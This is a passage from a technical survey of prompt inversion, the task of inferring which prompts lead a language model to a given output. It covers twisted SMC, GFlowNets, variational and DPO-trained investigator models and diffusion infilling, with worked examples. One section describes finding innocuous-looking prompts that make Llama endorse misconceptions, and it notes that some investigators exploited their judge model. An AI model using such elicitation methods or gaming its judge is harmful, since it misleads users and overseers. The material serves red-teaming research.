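up to a constant factor. The ideal twist is thus the probability of y averaged over all ways of finishing the prompt, with each ending weighted by its prior probability. If "What is the capital of" ends with "France?" 5% of the time, and only that ending ever leads to "Paris", with probability 0.5, its ideal twist is 0.025. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* reaches the same quantity under the name of a shaping function.

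The ideal twist also equals the average, over possible next tokens, of the ideal twist one token later. This recursion makes it possible to check and train a twist without finishing every prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also use the twist to improve the proposal. Their "twist-induced proposal" draws the next token with probability proportional to p(xₜ|sₜ₋₁) × ψₜ(sₜ), so it seldom picks a likely token that would make the prompt unlikely to produce the output. Ideal twists supply the total that left-to-right sampling needs and an ordinary language model lacks, so with them this proposal draws exact posterior samples one token at a time, and a single particle is enough.

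### Four partial prompts

Suppose the target completion is "Roger Federer" and prompts have five words, each one token long. The sampler has four particles and draws words from the prior. It resampled after the second word, so the particles started the third with equal weights. The figures in this example are invented.

| Partial prompt | Twist before the third word | Twist after it | Weight | Share | Copies |
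|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| who won wimbledon | 0.010 | 0.060 | 6.0 | 75% | 3 |
| which tennis player | 0.040 | 0.048 | 1.2 | 15% | 1 |
| who won the | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 7.5% | 0 |
| who is president | 0.008 | 0.0016 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 0 |

"Which tennis player" has nearly as high a twist as "who won wimbledon" but only a fifth of the weight. Most of its twist comes from the word "tennis", which the sampler already took into account when it resampled after the second token. Weighting that word in full again would count the same evidence twice.

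The ESS is 1.7, which is below 2, so the sampler resamples. It makes four draws, using the shares in the table as probabilities. The last column shows one likely result, with three copies of the first prompt and one of the second. The sampler then resets all weights to 1.

Each copy now continues on its own. Two copies of "who won wimbledon" draw "in", which raises the twist to 0.066 and gives each a weight of 1.1. The third draws "doubles", which makes Federer a less likely answer, so its twist falls to 0.006 and its weight to 0.1. "Which tennis player" draws "won" and gets a weight of 0.072/0.048, or 1.5. The ESS is now 3.1, so the sampler does not resample and carries the weights forward.

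At the fifth word, it runs the target model on each finished prompt to get the actual likelihood.

| Finished prompt | p(y\|x) | Factor for the last word | Final weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who won wimbledon in 2017 | 0.60 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 57% |
| who won wimbledon in 1985 | 0.00066 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.1% |
| who won wimbledon doubles 2017 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| which tennis player won most | 0.36 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 43% |

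The sampler returns one prompt, drawn according to these shares. The two initially identical particles ended up with very different shares because the year determines them and the prior does not favour 2017. A twist-induced proposal would have favoured that year when drawing the word.

### Learning the twist

The ideal twist is itself a sum over an enormous number of endings, so a network has to approximate it. Zhao and colleagues' method, contrastive twist learning, adjusts the network until each intermediate target πₜ matches the posterior distribution of t-token beginnings. It minimises the KL divergence of the posterior from πₜ, added up over all lengths, by moving the network's parameters θ in the direction

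E_posterior[∇ log ψₜ(sₜ)] − E_πₜ[∇ log ψₜ(sₜ)]

Here E stands for an average and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. The first term raises the twist on beginnings that come from true posterior samples. The second lowers it on beginnings that the current twist makes likely. If the network had a separate adjustable number for each beginning, and "who won wimbledon" made up 12% of the posterior but only 5% of πₜ, the update would raise that beginning's log twist in proportion to the 7-point gap. When the two percentages match for every beginning, the terms cancel and learning stops.

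Both averages need samples. For the second, importance sampling from the base model or the twist-induced proposal is enough. The first is harder because it needs posterior samples, which are what the method is meant to produce. When the completion comes from a model, one can draw a prompt from the prior and have the model answer it, which makes the prompt an exact posterior sample for that answer. For other targets, Zhao and colleagues run the sampler with its current twists and weight the finished sequences by their true scores. This may fail at the start if none of the early sequences comes near the target.

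They compared this with three other ways to train a twist. One method, borrowed from reinforcement learning (RL), penalises violations of the recursion that relates each twist to the next. SIXO trains a classifier to tell beginnings of posterior samples from ordinary ones, and uses the classifier's score as the log twist. FUDGE completes each beginning with the base model and learns to predict the result.

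The first test used a story model, TinyStories-33M, to find ten-token continuations that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary generation can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the same base-model proposal eventually came close to exact sampling. The twist-induced proposal, which uses the twists to guide the choice of each token instead of only to decide which particles survive, needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. With this proposal, resampling made no noticeable difference.

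### Recovering the middle of a story

In the experiment closest to prompt inversion, each story began "Once upon a time, there was a", and the sampler had to fill in the next 15 tokens given the 10 tokens after them. TinyStories-33M supplied both the prior over the missing text and the likelihood of the continuation, so the target distribution was p(x|y), where x is the missing text and y is the continuation.

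Zhao and colleagues trained one network for all continuations by giving it the ten known tokens as a second input. Any story the model writes contains 15 tokens that led to the next 10, so they could train on exact posterior samples. They also trained two samplers to write the missing text without twists. DPG (distributional policy gradient) learns to make posterior samples probable, while PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, learns from its own samples.

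The table gives the KL divergence in each direction for the 15-token task, averaged over 2,000 continuations, and for an easier task with two missing tokens and one known token. "Missed" is how much lower the sampler's log-probability is than the posterior's, averaged over true posterior samples. It is large if the sampler leaves out text that is probable under the posterior. "Misplaced" is how much lower the posterior's log-probability is than the sampler's, averaged over the sampler's own output. It is large if the sampler produces text that is improbable under the posterior. Lower is better for both.

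| Method | Missed, 15 tokens | Misplaced, 15 tokens | Missed, 2 tokens | Misplaced, 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 8.87 | 23.93 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| RL twists | 14.96 | 31.35 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| SIXO twists | 7.43 | 20.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE twists | 19.85 | 60.93 | 0.90 | 2.62 |
| DPG | 4.90 | 13.27 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PPO | 14.07 | 19.37 | 1.09 | 0.52 |

DPG did best throughout. Contrastive learning did worse than SIXO on the longer task, but it was at some disadvantage because it needs several samples per continuation, so each of its batches contained fewer continuations.

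Most methods were close to the posterior with two tokens, but none was with 15. A divergence of 4.90 means that a typical posterior sample is about 130 times less probable under DPG than under the posterior. For contrastive twists, the factor is about 7,000. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, each sampler would need roughly that many weighted draws to make up for its errors.

The difference shows in the sample texts for a continuation that began "others and make them feel safe". DPG's text led into it with "Mia loved to help", which fits. The text from contrastive twists mentioned a thin, pink dress and then ended with "Mia liked to", which leaves out the verb needed before "others".

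These figures are for single draws from each proposal, without resampling. They measure how well the learned twists guide sampling, not how close full SMC would have come with, for example, 500 particles. Zhao and colleagues used 500 weighted draws from DPG's sampler to put fairly tight upper and lower bounds on the probability of each continuation, which suggests that weighting can correct much of the error at this length.

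### How accurate the twist has to be

Small errors in the twist accumulate over a long prompt. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) say that a twist has error ε if it is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the average twist one step later. They proved that, in the worst case, the computation needed by any sampler that relies on such a twist grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2n/3) for n steps. At ε = 0.5, this quantity is about 58 for 15 tokens but about 4 × 10¹⁷ for 150, so a twist that is good enough for a short question may be useless for a page of instructions. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the quantity stays below a fixed limit however long the prompt is, and ordinary SMC needs only polynomial computation.

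A perfect twist doesn't remove the cost if the tokens come from the prior. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, showed that SMC then still needs a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of the length. They also proved an upper limit on the error of the final sample, measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. With perfect twists the limit is

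error ≤ n × √(C / K)

where C is the largest factor by which knowing y can raise the probability of a next token. In the Federer example, "2017" has a factor of about 9. With n = 5 and C = 10, 25,000 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Fewer would probably do in practice, since this is a guarantee for the worst case, but four particles are clearly an illustration and not a recipe.

Golowich and colleagues had a language model with one prompt imitate its own outputs under another prompt. The accuracy of the twist and the fit of the proposal both predicted SMC's sampling error well. On mathematics problems, SMC usually beat picking the best of 32 independent answers, but less accurate scores often went with more correct solutions. Good answers, like COLD's good ratings, therefore don't show that the samples have the right frequencies.

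Resampling also reduces variety. Three of the four particles above descend from one "who won wimbledon", so their final prompts are not independent evidence about the posterior. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measured this loss by counting distinct four-word sequences and concluded that a set of particles reliably gives one good sample, or a few at most. Getting 200 independent prompts would therefore take about 200 runs. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis–Hastings steps after resampling to make the copies differ again. For prompts, these steps could use the token edits described earlier.

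### From story middles to prompts

Twisted SMC can be applied to prompt inversion without changing its mathematics. The prior over prompts replaces the prior over story middles, and the probability of the model's answer replaces that of the continuation. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, with a fixed opening, a fixed length and a continuation in the same voice as the missing text. In prompt inversion, a chat model's answer is a different kind of text from the question, questions vary in length, and the prior and the likelihood may come from different models. The experiments make it plausible that learned twists could be applied to whole prompts, but they do not test this. Nando Tezoh and colleagues list a form of SMC called Rosenbluth Sequential Monte Carlo among possible replacements for their Metropolis–Hastings sampler,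 but they have not tried it.

Later work on twists has mostly treated the model's output, rather than the prompt, as the unknown. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) builds on contrastive twist learning to make a model's output meet constraints. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses learned twists to sample the outputs that a model should avoid. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) learns twists in advance for models that generate text by gradually unmasking it.

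*Verbalized Particle Posterior*, a recent system, infers prompts with SMC but without twists. Each particle is a complete instruction, such as a rule for classifying numbers, and the evidence is a set of labelled examples. The sampler weights instructions by how well they predict the 40 most recent examples, resamples when the ESS falls below half the number of particles, and has a language model revise the surviving instructions. It doesn't need twists because each particle is already a complete prompt, so its likelihood can be computed without looking ahead.

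On a task where the hidden rule was whether a number's digits have an even sum, this method reached 100% accuracy in every run. An unweighted vote among five independently optimised prompts averaged 67.2%, because wrong rules outvoted the right one. The best of the five also reached 100%, so the gain came from giving good prompts more weight, not from finding better ones. The paper describes its weighting scheme as pragmatic rather than a formal SMC sampler, and the weights leave out the prior. The results support using competing, weighted prompts when there are many examples to score them on. That is much easier than working from a single completion that arrives only after the prompt's last token.

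## Training a model to draw the prompts

Apart from the twist networks of the last section, the samplers described so far start from scratch on each target completion. A chain may take thousands of steps to find questions for "Roger Federer", and none of that work helps with "Rafael Nadal". An amortised sampler avoids this repetition because it is trained once to write prompts for any y. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning in general as moving the search that would otherwise happen for each input into the model's weights.

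Besides being slow, MCMC wastes information, as Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, because every candidate it scores could also be used to train a model. If a model has seen three peaks of a distribution at the corners of a rectangle, it may guess that there is a fourth at the remaining corner. An MCMC chain would have to pass through improbable regions to get there. In prompt inversion, a model that has found "who won wimbledon in 2017" might guess that a similar question works for the winner of another tournament. The guess can be wrong, and an amortised sampler has no acceptance step to correct it.

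### Learning from the model's own answers

Running the target model forwards is easy, so it can generate any number of training examples for inversion. Each example pairs a prompt x, drawn from the prior, with the target model's output y. Training then raises the probability that a second model, given y, assigns to each token of x. Li and colleagues train the first version of their investigator models this way.

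This approaches the posterior because of how often each prompt appears beside y. Suppose we draw 100,000 prompts in the "Paris" example. About 60,000 are the capital question, and the model answers "Paris" to 30,000 of them. The Louvre question adds 7,800 pairs with that answer, and the garbled string adds 950. Of the 38,750 pairs that end in "Paris", 77% contain the capital question, 20% the Louvre question and 2% the garbled string, in line with the posterior. For a given y, the average training loss is

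−Σ p(x|y) × log q(x|y), summed over prompts x

where q(x|y) is the probability that the second model gives to x. The loss is lowest when q(x|y) equals p(x|y). Nobody has to compute p(y) or run a chain. In the story-middle test of the last section, DPG came closest to the posterior, and it learned from exact pairs of this kind.

The prior in this posterior is the distribution of the training prompts. Li and colleagues trained one investigator on a million 64-token passages of web text and another on questions people had sent to a chatbot. Given the same y, the two should produce different prompts, and each set could be correct under its own prior.

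They had the target model pick the most probable token at every step instead of sampling at random, so each prompt has only one answer. This changes the distribution the trained model learns, because the likelihood becomes 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. If "Paris" is the most probable answer to the capital question and the garbled string, but not to the Louvre question, the trained model will give the capital question 98%, the garbled string 2% and the Louvre question 0%. Sampling the answers at random would avoid this.

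A harder problem is that the pairs include only answers the target model tends to write. If y is unusual, even a million pairs may contain nothing similar, and the inverter has to extrapolate. Li and colleagues found that supervised training produced prompts on the right subject, such as education for a text about teaching strategies, but that didn't reliably make y likely.

Reverse models learn the same kind of mapping by predicting text from right to left. *LEDOM* (2025) trains one on general text, so the model estimates what usually comes before y in that text, whoever wrote it. Suhail and colleagues train theirs from scratch on text generated by the target model. They start one sequence from every token in the vocabulary, let the target model continue it, reverse the result, and finish with 400 real prompts and their answers. Replacing those 400 prompts with 30,000 from another collection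 lowered the reconstructed prompts' BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with the originals, from 63.1 to 25.8.

### Prompts in proportion to a reward

Supervised training needs examples of prompts that lead to something like y. Without such examples, one can still score a candidate prompt x by multiplying its prior p(x) by its likelihood p(y|x). A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, uses such scores to train a policy, here a language model that writes prompts token by token, until the probability of writing x is proportional to a reward R(x). With R(x) = p(x) × p(y|x), the policy samples from the posterior.

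The method assigns a flow F(s) to each partial prompt s, equal to the total reward of all the complete prompts that begin with s. The policy is correct if it divides the flow among the possible next tokens t in the right proportions:

F(s) × q(t|s) = F(s followed by t)

The flow of a finished prompt is its reward. If we multiply the policy's token probabilities along a whole prompt, the intermediate flows cancel, leaving q(x) = R(x) / F(empty prompt). The flow at the empty prompt is the sum of all rewards, which is p(y).

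Jain and colleagues give a more general balance condition for objects such as molecules, which can be assembled in many orders. That condition needs a second policy to describe how to take an object apart. A prompt that grows from left to right can be built in only one way, so the partial prompts form a tree and the simpler condition is enough.

Suppose a model answers two-word crossword clues, the target completion is "Mars", and only four clues exist. The figures are invented.

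| Clue | Prior | Likelihood of "Mars" | Reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red planet | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 60% |
| red wine | 0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Roman god | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 30% |
| Roman name | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 9% |

The flow at "red" is 0.060 + 0.001, or 0.061, and the flow at "Roman" is 0.039. Together they give 0.100 at the empty prompt. The policy should therefore begin with "red" 61% of the time, although the prior begins with each word equally often. After "red" it should choose "planet" with probability 0.060/0.061, or 98.4%, and 61% of the time multiplied by 98.4% gives the 60% in the table. (Each flow is the prior probability of the partial prompt times its ideal twist.)

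With real prompts nobody can add up the rewards, so the policy has to learn the right proportions from individual prompts. One common training loss, called trajectory balance, is

[log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)]²

where Z is a learned number that stands in for p(y). Suppose Z is already 0.1 but the policy still matches the prior. For "red planet" the bracket is log(0.1 × 0.10 / 0.060), or −1.79, so training raises the probability of that clue. For "red wine" it is log(0.1 × 0.40 / 0.001), or 3.69, so training lowers it. Once the loss is zero for every clue, q is the posterior and Z is p(y).

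A correct policy has zero loss on every prompt, so the training prompts can come from any source that gives every prompt some chance of appearing. Hu and colleagues mix the policy's current samples, samples drawn at another temperature, and a store of earlier samples. A rare prompt that works well can then contribute to training many times, even if the policy would hardly ever generate it again.

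Hu and colleagues also use the fact that a text can stop after any token to remove Z and the learned flows. The flow that leaves s by stopping must equal the reward of s as a complete text, so F(s) = R(s) / q(stop|s). Substituting this into the balance condition for a beginning s and a longer beginning s′ gives

R(s) × q(tokens from s to s′) / q(stop|s) = R(s′) / q(stop|s′)

Every term comes from the policy or the reward. The loss squares the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides and sums the results over all pairs of positions. For a ten-token text, this gives 55 comparisons, while trajectory balance gives one.

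### From story infilling to prompts

Hu and colleagues first tested GFlowNet training on a distribution simple enough to check. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for random integers from 0 to 100, and it produced some numbers far more often than others. Reinforcement learning with PPO trained it to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because every valid number received the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to about 0.0001, down from 3.37.

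Hu and colleagues' infilling experiment comes closer to inversion. The sampler had to write the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story after reading the other four. Inverting a whole prompt is the same task with no text before the gap. The reward was the probability of the whole story, new sentence included, under a GPT-2 Large model that they had already fine-tuned on such stories. They trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others.

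| Method | Similarity to the real sentence (BERTScore) | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to fill the gap | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Supervised training on the 900 stories | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet training | 0.184 | 3.4 |

The GFlowNet's sentences led into the endings much better, but the comparison is a little unfair to supervised training, which had only 900 human-written examples. One can generate any number of stories from the model and train on them, as Li and colleagues did with their million pairs. The result favours GFlowNets when examples are scarce and a scoring function is available. Like COLD's ratings, the GFlowNet sentences' scores are not evidence about sampling frequencies.

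More recent work applies GFlowNets to prompts themselves. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, train GPT-2 to rewrite a user's request for an image. The reward multiplies the rewrite's probability under a reference model by an exponential score for the beauty and relevance of the resulting picture. In theory, the trained policy should produce each rewrite with probability proportional to this reward, but the prompts became more and more similar during plain GFlowNet training.

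Yun and colleagues noticed that a growing share of the network's units became almost inactive, and they suspect that this made it less able to learn new kinds of prompt. They also blame the reward, which arrives only at the end of the prompt and doesn't indicate which tokens contributed to it. To address these problems, they reset the last layer of the flow network at regular intervals, replay high-reward prompts more often, and reward the unfinished prompt for its fluency at each step. They report that these changes preserved the variety of the prompts. The balance condition guarantees the right distribution only if the loss reaches zero everywhere, and a network that has stopped exploring may never sample the prompts on which its loss is large.

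Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowPO*, look for instructions that help a model with a task such as judging the sentiment of a review. They start with the posterior over instructions given a small set of examples, using a language model's suggestions as the prior. They found that the likelihood of the examples was only weakly related to accuracy on new questions, so their reward instead multiplies the prior by the number of examples the model answers correctly.

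That substitution greatly changes the distribution. Suppose two instructions have equal priors and both get ten examples right, but one gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Under the posterior, the first instruction is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable as the second, but their counts are equal. The prior also shifts during training, because Cho and colleagues keep adding successful instructions to the prior model's input.

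GFlowPO finds instructions that work well, with an average accuracy of 78.7% on six classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which used ordinary reinforcement learning. But it trains a new prompt writer for each task, so it doesn't amortise across targets as an inverter would. Like BayesPO, it samples widely and then keeps the best prompt.

### Variational inference over prompts

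Li and colleagues' objective, given earlier, is the average over the investigator's own prompts of

log p(y|x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x|y)

With both weights at 1, this average equals log p(y) minus the KL divergence of q from the posterior. Since p(y) doesn't depend on q, maximising the average makes q as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference.

A GFlowNet has the same goal. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) explains that GFlowNet training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus whenever there is a fixed rule for taking objects apart. Left-to-right text always has such a rule. The two methods differ in their loss and in which prompts they learn from.

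Supervised inversion also has the posterior as its optimum, but its errors differ from those of variational training when the network doesn't reach that optimum. Suppose half of the posterior consists of prompts that ask the model to repeat y and half of prompts that y continues naturally. An investigator that matches the repetition half perfectly and never writes the other half has a variational loss of log 2, or 0.69. Its supervised loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to half of the true examples. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* calls the variational tendency mode-seeking and the supervised one mass-covering. The variational investigator is also unlikely to learn the missing half, because it trains on its own prompts and none of them belongs to that half.

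### What other weights aim for

In their main test, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. To find the optimum for weights other than 1, take β₁ outside the average and gather the remaining terms into one logarithm:

β₁ × average of log [ p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁) / q(x|y) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β₁ times the KL divergence of q from a distribution q* in which

q*(x|y) ∝ p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁)

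The best q is therefore q*. With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, q* raises the likelihood to the power 1.67 and the prior to the power 0.17, so even a perfectly trained investigator would not sample from the posterior.

If one prompt has a tenth of the prior probability of another, it needs ten times the likelihood to be equally probable under the posterior, but only 1.26 times under q*. In the "Paris" example, switching from the posterior to q* raises the garbled string's share from 2% to 55% and lowers the capital question's from 77% to 37%. The Louvre question has 8% under q*. These weights suit someone who wants varied prompts that work.

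Li and colleagues' prompts contain much less gibberish than this calculation suggests. Part of the reason, as they note, is that an investigator that starts as a pretrained language model tends to keep writing fluent text.

### "Repeat after me"

After supervised training, Li and colleagues train the investigator with direct preference optimization (DPO). The investigator generates several prompts x for the same output y, and the target model scores each one by p(y|x). DPO then raises the investigator's probability of the higher-scoring prompt in each pair relative to the lower-scoring one. A penalty keeps the investigator close to a reference model.

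They show that DPO approximately maximises their objective with equal weights if the reference is the prior. But in their algorithm, the reference is the investigator from the start of the round, which has already learned to take y into account. If that investigator had learned the exact posterior, the optimum of one round would be proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^(1 + 1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, because the likelihood would count once through the reference and again through the reward. Further rounds would increase the likelihood's weight even more.

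Some investigators collapsed to a single strategy. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", one wrote "repeat after me" followed by the target. Such prompts belong in the posterior, and may make up a large part of it when the target is an odd string, but an investigator that writes nothing else is of little use for finding other prompts that could produce y. Too many rounds of DPO could also sharply reduce performance and lead to gibberish.

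To get more variety, Li and colleagues train several investigators in turn and combine them in equal shares. Each new one receives the reward

log p(y|x) − λ log q_old(x|y)

where q_old is the mixture of the earlier investigators and λ is β₁ − β₂, here 0.5. Suppose q_old writes a certain "repeat after me" prompt with probability 10⁻² and a certain natural lead-in with probability 10⁻¹². The second term gives the lead-in an advantage of 0.5 × log(10¹⁰), or 11.5, which can outweigh a much lower likelihood. For the same target, a later investigator wrote the start of a supposed J. K. Rowling quotation, "Words are our". The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which solves an optimisation problem by averaging the solutions to a series of easier ones.

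The researchers made 4,096 test completions by having the base Llama-3.1 8B model continue 64-token passages from the web, so each completion had a known prompt. The aim was to find any prompt that made the completion at least as likely as the original passage did. The scores in the table are log-likelihoods of the completion y, so values nearer to zero are better. "Best" is the highest score among several prompts for each y, averaged over all y. Higher entropy means more variety.

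| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First round (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of the four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the score but more than halved the entropy. The second round moved away from repetition but greatly reduced the likelihood, and later rounds recovered most of that loss. The mixture has a lower average score than DPO alone but a higher best score, presumably because different strategies work for different completions. Given a passage about red pandas, the DPO investigator copied most of it into the prompt, a later one listed the animal's size and weight, and another began a news item about a genetic study.

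The mixture's entropy of 1.432 is exactly the average of the four rounds' entropies. A mixture of different distributions usually has more entropy than that average, and never less, so the figure probably understates the mixture's variety. Even so, variety isn't evidence that the mixture has the right proportions. The shares are equal because of the averaging rule, and the posterior might well give repetition 90% or 5%.

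Li and colleagues use their investigators in a way that moves the results further from posterior samples. They sample at a temperature of 0.8 and exclude the least probable tokens at each step. They usually generate 25 prompts and propose the one with the highest likelihood. Such investigators are also useful in red-teaming, where testers want many different prompts for the same unwanted behaviour.

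### Prompts that lead to false claims

An investigator can also work from a description of the answer instead of its exact words. Li and colleagues took common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and looked for prompts that would make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support them. One model writes a response that would express the misconception, and an investigator then writes a prompt for that response. When they skipped writing the response in an early experiment, DPO did no better than supervised training.

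In one of the 3,600 cases, the target was the belief that red capes anger bulls. The investigator generated a question about what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The model's answer was that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the animal's instinct to charge. The prompt is an ordinary question that never states the misconception, so this example shows how the model could mislead a real user.

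With 25 attempts for each misconception, supervised training succeeded in 81.7% of cases. The later stages added a few points, with DPO reaching 83.7% and the mixture 85.2%. Pooling all 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%, though part of that gain comes from having three times as many attempts.

The figures also depend on what counts as success. Li and colleagues used a copy of the target model to judge the responses, and they report some cases in which investigators exploited the judge. Another of their examples targets the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt is a first-person horror story about being bitten, and the model continues it by describing an enzyme that rewrites the victim's DNA. This is weaker evidence of a false belief than the bullfighting answer, because the model may have been writing fiction.

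### Filling in a prompt around its answer

The samplers described so far all write in a fixed direction, but a masked diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text. It starts with some tokens masked, predicts them from the visible text on both sides, keeps some of its predictions and repeats until no masks are left. For inversion, one would mask the prompt and leave the output y visible.

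If the model has learned the correct probabilities for every pattern of masks, revealing one token at a time gives an exact posterior sample. The model draws each token from its distribution given y and the tokens already revealed, and the product of these probabilities is p(x|y), whatever order the tokens are revealed in. Revealing several tokens together is faster but ignores how they depend on one another. In the "Mars" example, 39% of posterior samples begin with "Roman" and 60% end with "planet". A model that chose both words at once would write "Roman planet" 23% of the time, although no such clue exists.

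Public diffusion models nevertheless fill in prompts badly. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, trace this to the way developers train them to follow instructions. This training hides only tokens in the response and always shows the whole prompt, so the model is not trained to predict a prompt from its response, although the network's design allows it.

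They tested two such models, LLaDA and Dream, on school mathematics problems. Each had to fill in 128 masked tokens at the start of the text, with 16 solved examples to guide it. LLaDA filled most of the space with end-of-text markers. With the solved examples alone, Dream's accuracy was 79.3% and LLaDA's was 73.1%. Putting the filled-in text before the question reduced Dream's accuracy to 54.3% and LLaDA's to either 69.8% or 64.8%, as the paper gives both figures.

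The remedy is to mask tokens across both the prompt and the response. For each training example, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi drew a random fraction between 0 and 1, masked that share of all these tokens, and trained the model to restore them. They then masked parts of the instructions in prompt templates for grading texts and had the retrained models fill them in from 16 graded examples. The table shows the rank correlation between the grades LLaDA then gave and people's grades on two collections of texts.

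| Extra training for LLaDA | BigGen-Bench | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.087 |
| Masking responses only | 0.406 | 0.504 |
| Masking prompts and responses | 0.548 | 0.465 |
| Prompts and responses, then responses only | 0.525 | 0.535 |

Masking prompts as well as responses clearly helped on BigGen-Bench, but on SummEval it beat response-only masking only after a second stage of training. These scores also depend on how well each model grades, because the same model wrote and followed the instructions. A better test of the instructions is to give them to a model that didn't write them. When the untrained LLaDA used the best retrained model's instructions for SummEval, its correlation rose from 0.087 to 0.288.

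One of the templates originally described its five grades in words, from "very poor" to "excellent". The model replaced the descriptions with numbers such as 1.2, 1.8 and 4.8. A person would be unlikely to write a grading guide like that, but it encouraged decimal scores, which matched the human ratings better. The retrained model had several worked examples and most of a template, and Fujinuma and Sakaguchi kept the candidate that did best on the examples. With only one answer visible and the whole prompt masked, the model would have far less information, and the number of masks would limit the prompt's length in advance.

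## What makes the recovered prompts natural

The Markov chain that edits questions token by token returned readable prompts, while the searches it was compared with returned mostly gibberish. Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute this to the prior. But the chain also started from a fluent question, unlike the searches in the main comparison, and it drew samples, whereas they looked for a minimum. Any of these differences could have made its prompts more natural.

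### The comparison with token search

Nando Tezoh and colleagues took 371 question–answer pairs from the NQ-Open test set and gave each method only the answer. Their fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B model supplied the probabilities throughout.

The three baselines all started from ten random tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a maximum-likelihood token search that uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tries a batch of single-token swaps and keeps the best. GCG-Reg adds the fluency term −log p(x), so it searches for the MAP prompt. GD-PEZ runs gradient descent on the prompt's embeddings and moves them to the nearest real tokens before computing each gradient.

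GCG's prompts made the answers much more probable than the original questions did, but had almost no fluency. The prompts from GCG-Reg and GD-PEZ made the answers about as probable as the original questions did, and were also far from fluent. The chain's prompts made the answers slightly less probable than the original questions did, but came closest to the original questions in fluency.

The fluency result is partly circular because the model that measured fluency was also the chain's prior. GCG-Reg had the same advantage but could not benefit from it when started from random tokens.

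Matching the original questions on likelihood is probably easy, because a model with a billion parameters can't answer many trivia questions, and even the right question may give the right answer a low probability. Nando Tezoh and colleagues print 13 of the chain's prompts with the model's answers, and only two of those answers are as expected. Here are one success and two misses.

| Expected answer | The chain's prompt | The model's answer to it |
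|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Vettel | who the most professional racing driver is in the current century | Sebastian Vettel |
| The Triple Entente, or Allied Powers | was the and fought in ww1 together too? | France |
| 1962 | when did the first superamas song come out | 1987 |

The original prompt for the last row asked when the Petrified Forest became a national park. The mismatch isn't necessarily a sampling error. If the model doesn't know the date, it may give 1962 about the same probability after any question that asks for a year, in which case questions about songs belong in the posterior too. But someone reading the recovered prompt would learn only that the answer was a date.

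A language model then judged which of the four prompts was most likely to produce the expected answer. It chose the chain's prompt in 329 of the 371 cases (89%), GD-PEZ's in 23, GCG's in 13 and GCG-Reg's in 6. In a separate rating of grammar from 0 to 1, the chain's prompts mostly scored between 0.9 and 1, while scores for the other methods' prompts peaked between 0.4 and 0.5.

The judge's instructions listed naturalness and non-English characters as criteria alongside relevance, so its plausibility verdict partly measures fluency again. They also named the four methods, so the judging may not have been blind to which method wrote each prompt. But the margin was wide and the rivals' prompts were garbled, so this can't explain much of the difference. A bigger problem is that all the rivals in the comparison had started from random tokens.

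### The same start for every method

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also ran the three rivals from the reverse model's questions and measured likelihood and fluency again, without the judge.

| Method | Fluency from random tokens | Fluency from a reverse-model question | Likelihood from a reverse-model question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Far below the original questions | Better, but still far below | Well above the original questions |
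| GD-PEZ | Far below | Better, but still far below | About the same |
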